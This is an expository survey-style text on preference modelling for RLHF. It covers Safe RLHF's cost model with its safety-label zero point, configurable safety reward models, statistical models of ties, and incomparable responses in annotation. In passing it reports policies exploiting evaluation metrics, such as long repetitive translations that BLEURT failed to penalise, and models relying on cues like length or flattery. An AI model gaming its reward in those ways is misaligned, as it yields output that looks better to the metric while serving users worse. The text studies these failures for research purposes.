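In Safe RLHF, the reward model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also needs a meaningful zero, because policy training maximises reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. The zero of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary, so "keep the cost below zero" would mean nothing. A weighted sum of reward and cost does not have this problem, because adding 100 to every cost lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

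Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point with the safety labels. Let *C* be the cost of a response, and let *s* be +1 if its label is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. In each pair, *w* now marks the *more harmful* response and *l* the less harmful one. The loss for the pair is:

$$L_C = -\log \sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log \sigma(s_w C_w) - \log \sigma(s_l C_l)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

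These extra terms, which resemble a separate classifier, also follow from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a response *y*₀ lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than *y*₀, which has probability σ(*C* − 0) = σ(*C*) under the model. A safe response is less harmful than *y*₀, which has probability σ(0 − *C*) = σ(−*C*). Writing both cases as σ(*sC*) gives the extra terms in the loss. Each annotated pair thus supplies three comparisons, one between the two real responses and one between each of them and *y*₀. Nobody has to write *y*₀, because the safety labels already give the results of the comparisons with it.

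The locked-house example shows how this fixes the zero point of the cost scale. The full instructions (A) have a cost of 3 and an unsafe label, and the partial answer (B) has a cost of −1 and a safe label. The three loss terms are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.31, for a total of 0.38. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the gap between A and B at 4, so the first term does not change, but B's cost is now +1 despite its safe label. The total loss rises to 1.34, and training pushes B's cost back down.

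The boundary also gives the cost model a common zero point across prompts, which the reward model lacks. Every prompt has its own imaginary *y*₀ with a cost of zero, so a positive cost means "probably unsafe" whatever the user asked.

A large cost is harder to interpret. Under the classification terms, a cost of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe. This measures how sure people are that a response is unsafe, not how much damage it would do. Everyone might label both a crude insult and a workable plan for a massacre as unsafe. Only the pairwise term can then separate the two, and it too reflects only how often people rank one above the other, not by how much.

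There is some evidence that the scores track severity anyway. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual responses and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. Responses with worse grades had higher costs on average, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, the grading scale's boundary between unsafe and safe.

Dai and colleagues also trained a model on only the harmlessness comparisons, without the classification terms. It predicted 69.5% of preferences but only 55.4% of safety labels. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this, because the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped. With the extra terms, the first-round cost model predicted 74.47% of preferences and 95.62% of safety labels. The safety labels therefore improved the rankings too, which is partly expected because annotators had to rank every safe response above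 every unsafe one.

### How accurate the two models are

Both models started from LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues collected new data and trained new models in each of three rounds. In later rounds, they limited the size of the scores with a small penalty on the square of each one. The last column of the table below comes from their counts of safe and unsafe responses in each round's pairs.

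| Round | Reward model: ranking | Cost model: ranking | Cost model: safety label | Share of safe responses in the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.13% | 74.47% | 95.62% | 49% |
| 2 | 75.73% | 76.07% | 84.54% | 70% |
| 3 | 77.32% | 74.17% | 85.88% | 89% |

Label noise limits how far the models' ranking accuracies could have risen above the observed 74% to 78%. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular response in a pair with probability *p*. Two annotators then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 69% on helpfulness implies a *p* of about 0.81, so even a perfect model would match one annotator's choices only about 81% of the time. The limit for harmlessness is about 79%. Both limits are lower if some pairs are harder than others. Quality checks may have made the final labels cleaner than this, but the models were probably close to what the data allowed.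 If so, clearer questions would help more than a larger reward model.

The safety accuracies don't show how many unsafe responses the cost model catches. By the third round, the policy had become much safer, and 89% of the responses in the new pairs were safe. If the test set had the same mix, a model that called every response safe would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 85.88% for the cost model. The cost model could still be more useful, since it can catch some unsafe responses.

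The team also trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. The reward model reached 73.95% accuracy on helpfulness rankings, and the cost model reached 70.44% on harmlessness rankings and 85.83% on safety labels. Researchers still use the released models as automatic judges, for example in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), so the models' mistakes can also affect later methods' scores.

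### Why a plain classifier is not enough

The safety label provides the cost's zero point, so a safety classifier could serve as the cost without the harmlessness rankings. Dai and colleagues tried this with the classifier's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, and it improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did.

Ji and colleagues report figures for a similar test on BeaverTails. They replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with Alpaca-7B, the model they started from.

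| Cost signal during training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| None; one reward model for overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |

The average does badly because a response that is certainly dangerous in one category and harmless in the other 13 gets a cost of only 1/14, or about 0.07. Ji and colleagues found that the number of categories a response violates is a poor measure of how harmful it is.

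Taking the highest probability avoids this problem, but a confident classifier gives nearly the same probability to a bad response and a terrible one, so the policy gets almost no credit for moving from terrible to bad. The rankings help separate the two because annotators also compare pairs in which both responses are unsafe. These made up 44% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence for asking separate questions than it seems. That model learned from a single overall preference, but it was also trained without a constraint, so it differs from the model in the first row in two ways.

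### Do the two models measure two things?

Models trained on separate labels can still end up measuring the same thing. Ji and colleagues report that the reward model's scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which suggests that the reward model is not just a second safety model. But the reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, which could hide a correlation among responses to the same prompt.

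The annotators' instructions suggest two relationships between helpfulness and harmlessness. When a request is harmful, a response that carries it out more fully is both more helpful and more dangerous. Among safe responses, the two criteria are positively related, because useful advice also counts in a response's favour on harmlessness. The two scores should therefore conflict on some pairs and agree on others, and an average correlation near zero could be a mixture of both.

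It is also unclear whether people can judge helpfulness without thinking about harm. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that annotators had trouble with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and wrote detailed guides for them. Two published examples from PKU-SafeRLHF illustrate the difficulty. In one, a user asks how to hack a government database, and both responses explain how. The annotators ranked the first as more helpful and the second as safer, separating the two criteria as intended. In the other, a user facing a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response gives a method, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests asking a lawyer about legal ways to settle. The annotators ranked the response suggesting a lawyer higher on both criteria.

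That second judgment is defensible if the user's real goal is to end the lawsuit, but wrong if helpfulness means doing what the user literally asked, as the BeaverTails instructions define it. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines put more weight on accuracy, information and following instructions, and leave more room for interpretation. A reward model trained on many judgments like the bribery one would learn some harm avoidance. Harm would then count twice in the combined objective, and the trade-off weight would understate how much safety mattered.

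Reward models with many labelled outputs show a similar overlap. ArmoRM, a public model, gives each response 19 scores, with names such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. In informal tests on 1,600 responses from Bai and colleagues' data, the rank correlation was 0.84 between its safety and harmlessness scores and 0.71 between safety and helpfulness. Correlation alone doesn't prove that a score is mislabelled, since good responses are often good in several ways. A better test is to compare responses that differ mainly in one quality. In about 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the safety score was higher for it 71% of the time. That difference could easily be chance, but a pure safety score should have been near 50% unless the more helpful responses also happened to be safer. The dataset had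 no safety ratings to check this.

ArmoRM's scores all come from one shared network, whereas Safe RLHF trains two complete models. Using two models removes one source of overlap between the scores, but it cannot remove overlap already in the annotators' judgments.

### Safety models that read the rules

A cost model's zero also depends on a particular list of harms. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, for example, a strong opinion on a political question counts as unsafe, which would be a poor rule for an app that helps students practise debating. To move the boundary, a developer would have to collect new labels and retrain the cost model.

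*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a safety model that takes a written set of rules as input, along with the conversation and the latest response. This Configurable Safety Reward Model scores how well the response complies with the rules. It is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and it computes the score from the relative probabilities it gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

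The model had to learn from the training data that the same response can be safe under one set of rules and unsafe under another. The team used a language model to write two new rules for each existing conversation, one that would forbid the response and one that would allow it. They then added and removed rules to produce new labels without more human annotation.

The team also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. It kept a strict and lenient pair only if a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that the strict version caught more than 95% of the responses that the lenient one caught. In a manual check of 100 pairs, 85% were in the intended order. The training loss combines classification with pairwise comparison, as in Safe RLHF. However, many of the comparisons involve one response under two rules, and the response should score as safer under the lenient one.

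The approach worked well on some unfamiliar rules. CoSApien tests models on 200 prompts, with rules for settings such as game development and language learning. The model's F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 0.946 on this test, compared with 0.869 for the best competing model and 0.815 without the specially written rules in its training data. On DynaBench, which also has unfamiliar rules, its lead over the untuned version of Llama was much smaller, at 0.758 against 0.734. The model also ranked 76.3% of a selection of Safe RLHF's comparisons correctly, compared with 59% to 64% for three other safety models. However, it had trained on data from that source.

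However, the model doesn't fully follow changes to its rules. Jiang and colleagues took BeaverTails responses that violated a single category and checked how often the model called them unsafe. With the relevant rule in place, it did so 84.3% of the time. Deleting the rule reduced this by only 12.5 percentage points, so the model still called most of the responses unsafe. Replacing the rule with explicit permission reduced it by 70.8 points. A developer who wants to allow something therefore has to permit it explicitly, because the model otherwise applies the norms in its training data.

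The team then trained policies for five of the CoSApien settings, using the product of the safety score and a separate helpfulness score. Their safety model gave the best combined result in all five. With REINFORCE++, the reinforcement learning method they tested, the policies were less safe in every setting than policies trained with untuned Llama as the safety model, but their combined result was better because they were much more helpful. In the Arab publisher setting, for example, safety was 0.766 against 0.916, while helpfulness was 4.75 against 3.80. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much safety the publisher would give up for a more useful assistant.

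## Ties: dropped, split or modelled

Two responses may still tie when annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Two refusals can be equally unhelpful, and two pancake recipes equally safe. The annotation interface determines how annotators can label such a pair. Developers then have to drop the tie, split it between the two responses, or use a formula that accounts for ties.

### How ties enter the data

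Many preference datasets contain no ties because annotators have no way to record one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that labelling guidelines typically exclude ties explicitly. An annotator with no preference still has to pick a response, and that pick looks the same in the data as a firm judgment.

A graded scale keeps more information. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta asked annotators to pick a response and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained the reward model with a loss that encouraged a wider score gap where the preference was stronger. The weakest grade still doesn't distinguish annotators who saw a tiny difference from those who could not decide.

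Developers often discard weak preferences, as Bai and colleagues did. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team left similar responses out of its DPO data, while the Qwen2 team avoided close pairs by pairing the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still call filtering out close pairs a common heuristic. They found that these pairs can destabilise preference training but also contain useful information.

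A third option, borrowed from chess, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Chatbot rankings have used this rule. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and may declare a tie. The median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots and 21.1% among closely matched pairs. Counting ties as half-votes tended to give smaller leads than dropping them.

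Recent work outside text has not settled on one way to handle ties. For generated video, *SoliReward* (2025) adds pairs of equally good videos to the training data, so that the reward model is less likely to give a few videos extreme scores that a generator could exploit. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simple puzzle games, compared dropping ties with giving each side half the credit and found no consistent difference.

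### Two formulas with room for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades ago. In the original model, a judge perceives the score gap *d* plus random noise and picks the first response if the total is above zero. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper argued that people cannot perceive very small differences. Their judge picks the first response only if the perceived gap is above a threshold α, picks the second only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

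$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

Researchers usually state the threshold α as ν = e^α. Two equal responses then tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so they tie half the time when ν = 3, which is a threshold of about 1.1. At that threshold, with a gap of 2, the better response wins with probability σ(0.9) = 0.71, loses with probability σ(−3.1) = 0.04, and ties with probability 0.25.

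The threshold also changes the odds of a win against a loss. With a gap of 2 they are 7.4 to 1 under Bradley–Terry and 16.5 to 1 under Rao–Kupper. In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a model that keeps the original odds. He then required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

$$\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})} = e^{d}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss})}$$

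A win has a share of 1, a loss e^(−*d*) and a tie 2νe^(−*d*/2), and dividing each share by the total gives the probability of each outcome. With ν = 1 and a gap of 2, the shares are 1, 0.14 and 0.74, giving probabilities of 0.53 for a win, 0.07 for a loss and 0.39 for a tie. Setting ν = 1 gives the same results as two independent Bradley–Terry votes, each with half the gap, where 2–0 is a win and 1–1 is a tie.

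| Score gap | Bradley–Terry: win / loss | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 |

In the locked-house example, the full instructions (A) scored 4 points higher on helpfulness than the refusal (C). Under Davidson's model with these settings, a fifth of annotators would call the two equally helpful, which seems high.

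Chen and colleagues chose these values of ν by assuming that equal responses tie half the time, rather than estimating them from data. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a DPO variant on the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 0.5, which makes equal responses tie only 24% of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, set ν to 5, which makes them tie 67% of the time.

### What dropping and splitting do to the scores

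The two models give different verdicts on the simpler treatments. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2 and annotators tie as often as one of the models predicts. A developer then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to many such judgments:

| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap if annotators follow Rao–Kupper | Fitted gap if annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
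| Split them evenly, or force a random choice | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the estimated reward gap between two responses under Davidson's model, because the remaining judgments have exactly the Bradley–Terry odds. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. Splitting ties shrinks it under both models.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the shrinkage for the Rao–Kupper model. They assume that annotators who see a tie but must choose a response do so at random. Under this assumption, the fitted reward gap is always too small, regardless of the amount of data, and the error can reach log((1 + ν²)/2ν). With ν = 3, small gaps shrink by about a quarter and large ones by at most 0.51 points.

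Annotators may report ties more often for helpfulness than for harmlessness, or the reverse. Dropping or splitting ties can then distort the reward and the cost by different amounts, which changes the effect of a given trade-off weight.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a correction for datasets without recorded ties. It estimates the shrinkage and subtracts it during training. They tested it on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. With ν at 5, it raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, responses from the version trained with the correction beat those from the version trained with ordinary DPO 55.8% of the time with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2, excluding ties.

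### Tied pairs in DPO

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep the close pairs they would normally discard. They had no human-labelled ties, so they constructed them. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model translated each sentence 32 times, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored each version against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly higher-scoring one counted as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese–English and about 800 for French–English.

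For summaries of Reddit posts, the team first trained a model with DPO on all the human comparisons. For each post, it then treated the pair with the smallest score gap as tied, about 15% of all pairs. The team used a separate preference model to compare the finished policies' summaries with 256 written by people.

The team trained ordinary DPO with and without the tied pairs, and trained Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO with the tied pairs. In the two new versions, a clear pair pushes the score gap up and a tied pair pushes it towards zero. The table below shows results for a range of KL penalties, with the divergence from the starting model in brackets. Where several runs had the same best translation score, the table gives the smallest divergence among them.

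| Training | Chinese–English: best BLEURT score | Summaries: best win rate | Summaries: win rate at a divergence near 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 71.5% (57.1) | 63.7% (10.0) |
| Ordinary DPO, with ties | 66.6 (18.2) | 69.5% (70.7) | 57.8% (7.6) |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 68.0% (12.5) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson DPO, with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 71.5% (54.1) | 67.2% (9.9) |

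The first row leaves out one translation run that scored 67.7 by writing long, repetitive text that BLEURT failed to penalise.

Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse but kept the policy closer to the starting model. Chen and colleagues explain the second effect with the formula for the ideal DPO policy. If people would split evenly between two responses, the ideal policy keeps the same ratio between the responses' probabilities as the starting model. Half of the translation pairs were ties, so half of the data tended to keep the policy close to the starting model.

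The new versions matched ordinary DPO's best Chinese–English score at less than half the divergence. The results for summaries are less certain, since a difference of 3 or 4 points could be chance with 256 examples. There was hardly any benefit on French–English, where ordinary DPO on clear pairs scored 76.5 at a divergence of 10.7 and the Davidson version scored 76.6 at 10.3. One Rao–Kupper run produced translations 57% longer than the references at a divergence of only 11.8, so a small divergence does not rule out exploiting the metric.

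The clearest benefit was on new ties. With the weakest KL penalty in this test, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave held-out tied translations score gaps that averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 13, so it assigned near-certain preferences to pairs with no real winner. The standard deviation for the Rao–Kupper version was 1.3. When the Rao–Kupper formula was used to classify pairs, that version correctly classified 72% of the ties, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO.

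In an expanded version of the study, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report improvements over DPO in mathematical reasoning. In these experiments, a tied pair consisted of two solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts.

### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues wanted to compare the two kinds of training on real ties, but they had no human-labelled dataset and could not afford to make one, which they call the main limitation of their work. Instead, they used two language models to judge whether the responses in each of Bai and colleagues' pairs were equally good. Given the same instructions and more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. This fourfold difference shows how much the number of ties depends on which model is judging.

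The team then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a Rao–Kupper version of it. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose and did best when every pair was a tie.

That last result supports learning from ties less than it seems to. DPO training normally begins with the policy equal to the starting model, so every implicit score gap is zero. The Rao–Kupper loss for a tie is lowest when the gap is zero, so training on a dataset of only ties does not change the model. The comparison was therefore probably between an unchanged model and one trained with ordinary DPO on arbitrary winners. It shows that forcing choices on tied pairs does damage, which fits Chen and colleagues' results.

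### Ties as a way to remove bad habits

Ties can be useful without a new loss function. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, add tied pairs to ordinary training, either by choosing the winner at random or by including each pair once in each direction. Including both directions gives the loss −log σ(*d*) − log σ(−*d*), which is smallest when the gap *d* is zero. Apart from a constant, this is the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie with the threshold set to zero.

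Training on ties is meant to stop a model from relying on features that merely accompany good responses, such as length or flattery. If two responses are equally good but one is longer, a model can score them equally only by ignoring length. Thornley and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as lobby size almost perfectly tracked quality. When they reversed that correlation in testing, accuracy was 64%. It rose to 87% when ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details made up 30% of the training data. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%.

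These ties did no harm when the test data resembled the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues' ties made ordinary DPO worse. The experiments differ in several ways, including the share of ties and the labels. Thornley and colleagues saw an improvement only when the test data differed from the training data, a case Chen and colleagues did not set out to measure.

Some ties are more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally, and that its effect grows with the mistaken gap between the scores. They therefore train a model on ordinary preferences first and then select the ties with the widest gaps. Training on these ties reduced the reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger random sample of ties did.

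### One explanation for every "no preference"

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both treat a tie as evidence that two responses are close together on a single scale. The Chatbot Arena votes partly fit this, since ties were more common between evenly matched chatbots. But two chatbots can also be evenly matched because each is better at different things.

*EditReward* (2025), on image editing, reports that two images that tie overall often have opposite strengths, such as one following the instructions better and the other looking better. It replaces such a tie with two labels, one preferring each image. In a model that gives each image a single score, though, the two labels together still push the difference between the scores towards zero.

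Some definitions of a tie include such conflicts by design. Guo and colleagues call two responses tied if they have the same weighted total for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they express uncertainty, so a gain on one quality can cancel a loss on another. Chen's slides for the 2025 study describe a translation experiment in which two responses are tied if different metrics rank them differently. This definition is reasonable if the metrics are imperfect measures of the same quality, but helpfulness and harmlessness are different qualities.

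An annotator who has to choose between the full instructions for getting into the house and the refusal in one overall judgment may be unable to decide and tick "no preference". Either model then pulls the two scores together, as if the dangerous answer and the refusal were about equally good. If asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the same annotator could have preferred the instructions for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness.

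## Incomparable responses: what a forced choice hides

Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between the full instructions for getting into the locked house (A) and the careful partial answer (B). A Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores whatever caused the split, and there are at least four possible causes.

### Four causes of an even split

The responses may be tied, so that all annotators find them equally good and pick one arbitrarily. Annotators may also have a preference but misread a response or click carelessly, which is random error. Or they may disagree, with half firmly preferring A and half firmly preferring B.

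The last possibility is that each annotator can't rank the pair. A is more useful and B is safer, and the annotator has no settled view of how much usefulness is worth how much safety. The responses are then incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal.

Asking the same person twice, or slightly improving one of the responses, helps to tell these cases apart:

| Cause of the split | Same person asked again | One response slightly improved |
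|---|---|---|
| Tie | May switch | The improved response wins |
| Random error | May switch | Little change until people read more carefully |
| Disagreement between people | Gives the same answer | Few people change sides |
| One person's inability to rank | May switch | Often still picks the other response |

Random error and inability to rank look the same in both columns. More careful reading should eliminate random error, but it may not help someone who can't rank A and B, because they may already understand both perfectly.

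People often change their choice when they compare the same two responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, people preferred the same response the second time in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% if they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that a single choice doesn't reliably record even one person's preference.

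Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, investigated the causes of such reversals. In PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to people having no preference. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

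They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These cases are the closest to incomparability. The team selected only contradictory scores, so the counts don't show how common each cause is in ordinary data. The classification also involves guessing what an annotator was thinking.

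In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the same pattern holds when people judge responses, unstable labels would make a cost model too lenient as well as less precise. But some of the gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

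The best evidence on disagreement between people comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously published only combined labels. Annotators picked opposite sides in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The team then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was the most common reason, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual mistakes and other errors played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

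Some of the disagreements were about safety. One MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, and the other listed some.

Reward models largely failed to capture these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged scores and measured the gap between the rewards it predicted for the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, it averaged 1.34, nearly as large as where they agreed.

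The team attributes most of the disagreement to differences in individual taste. But each judgment on a pair came from a different person, so the data can't show how many annotators would have made the same choice a week later. Some of the apparent disagreement could come from annotators who couldn't rank the pair but had to choose anyway.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use small improvements to show that two options are not equal. Suppose an annotator has no preference between responses A and B, and A+ is a version of A that is slightly more helpful and no more dangerous. The annotator will prefer A+ to A. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would also be better than B, so if the annotator still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B are not equal.

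Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), used it to argue that options can be "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The difference matters little for preference data, because a forced choice hides both incommensurability and parity.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Learning that he would be slightly more useful in the fight would not settle his choice, so the options are not equal.

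A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that in such cases one option is better or the two are equal, and the person choosing just doesn't know which. Wang disagrees but leaves the argument for elsewhere. Annotators' choices can't settle the dispute, because an annotator who is unsure which response is better will stay undecided after a small improvement to one of them, just as an annotator who finds them incomparable would. The dispute matters to developers because more information or better-trained annotators should eventually produce a ranking if the difficulty is only uncertainty, but otherwise may produce only a more confident-looking guess.

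A person who can't rank A and B can still avoid bad trades. The standard argument that they are irrational is that other people could exploit them. Someone who has A+ might trade it for B, since they prefer neither, and then trade B for A for the same reason. They end up with A, which is worse than A+. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second trade and keep B, without having to decide whether B is better than A.

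### An annotator with two utilities

What would such a person do if an interface made them choose? Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work this out for someone with two utilities, here helpfulness and harmlessness. Let Δ₁ be the first response's lead on helpfulness and Δ₂ its lead on harmlessness. The responses are incomparable if Δ₁ and Δ₂ have opposite signs. (The printed condition has a sign error and describes a response that is better on both.)

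To make the forced choice, the person gives helpfulness a weight *w* between 0 and 1, gives harmlessness the rest, and picks the response with the higher total. The person has no fixed weight, so *w* is different each time. It follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean *t* and a strength *s* that keeps it close to the mean when *s* is large. Lemma 4 in the paper gives the resulting probability of choosing the first response:

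$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The first response wins if its total lead, *w*Δ₁ + (1 − *w*)Δ₂, is positive. When *s* is large, *w* is roughly normal with mean *t* and standard deviation τ, so the total lead is also roughly normal, with the numerator as its mean and the denominator as its standard deviation.

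To a developer, this looks like a person who gives each response one score and sometimes makes mistakes. The numerator is the score gap at the average weight, and the denominator is the noise. Unlike in the Bradley–Terry model, the noise depends on the pair. It is largest when the two leads are big and favor different responses, which is when the person finds the choice hard.

In the locked-house example, if harmlessness is minus the cost, A has utilities of 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and B has 2 and 1, so Δ₁ is 2 and Δ₂ is −4. If the mean weight on helpfulness is 2/3, which corresponds to a trade-off weight of 0.5 on cost, and the strength is 20, then the numerator is 4/3 − 4/3 = 0, so the annotator picks A half the time.

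Raising A's helpfulness by 0.3 gives A+ and makes the numerator 0.2. With τ at about 0.105, the denominator is 0.105 × 6.3 = 0.66, and the probability rises to only 62%. The normal approximation is slightly off, as the exact beta distribution gives about 52% before the improvement and 64% after. For A to win 90% of the time, its helpfulness would have to rise by about 1.5.

If the two responses had been truly tied, with the same helpfulness and the same cost, the 0.3 improvement would have decided every comparison, because it helps at any positive weight. The same is true of A+ against A:

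| Comparison | Score gap at the mean weight | How often the first response wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 50% |
| A+ against B | 0.2 | 62% |
| A+ against A | 0.2 | 100% |

No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these rates. The rates also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A+ to beat B every time. If a dataset contains equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for A+, 0 for B and −0.60 for A. These scores predict that A beats B only 35% of the time, although annotators split evenly between them. Adding a slightly better version of A to the data has pushed A's score well below B's.

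A majority over many forced choices still roughly recovers the intended trade-off, because under this model the response with the higher total at the average weight wins more than half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly say that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible.

However, the average weight may depend on how people are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment with two options that differed on pollution and one other criterion. When 104 people chose directly, 48% took the less polluting option. Another 170 people did a matching task, stating what would make the two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured the less polluting option. A majority vote therefore recovers the trade-off people make when asked in one particular way, and asking differently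 might produce another.

Benavoli and colleagues assume that the weight varies and don't test this on annotators. If it does vary, people should reverse themselves more often when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, which we wouldn't expect from ordinary random error. PKU-SafeRLHF would be a good starting point for a test, since its separate labels show which pairs of responses involve that conflict.

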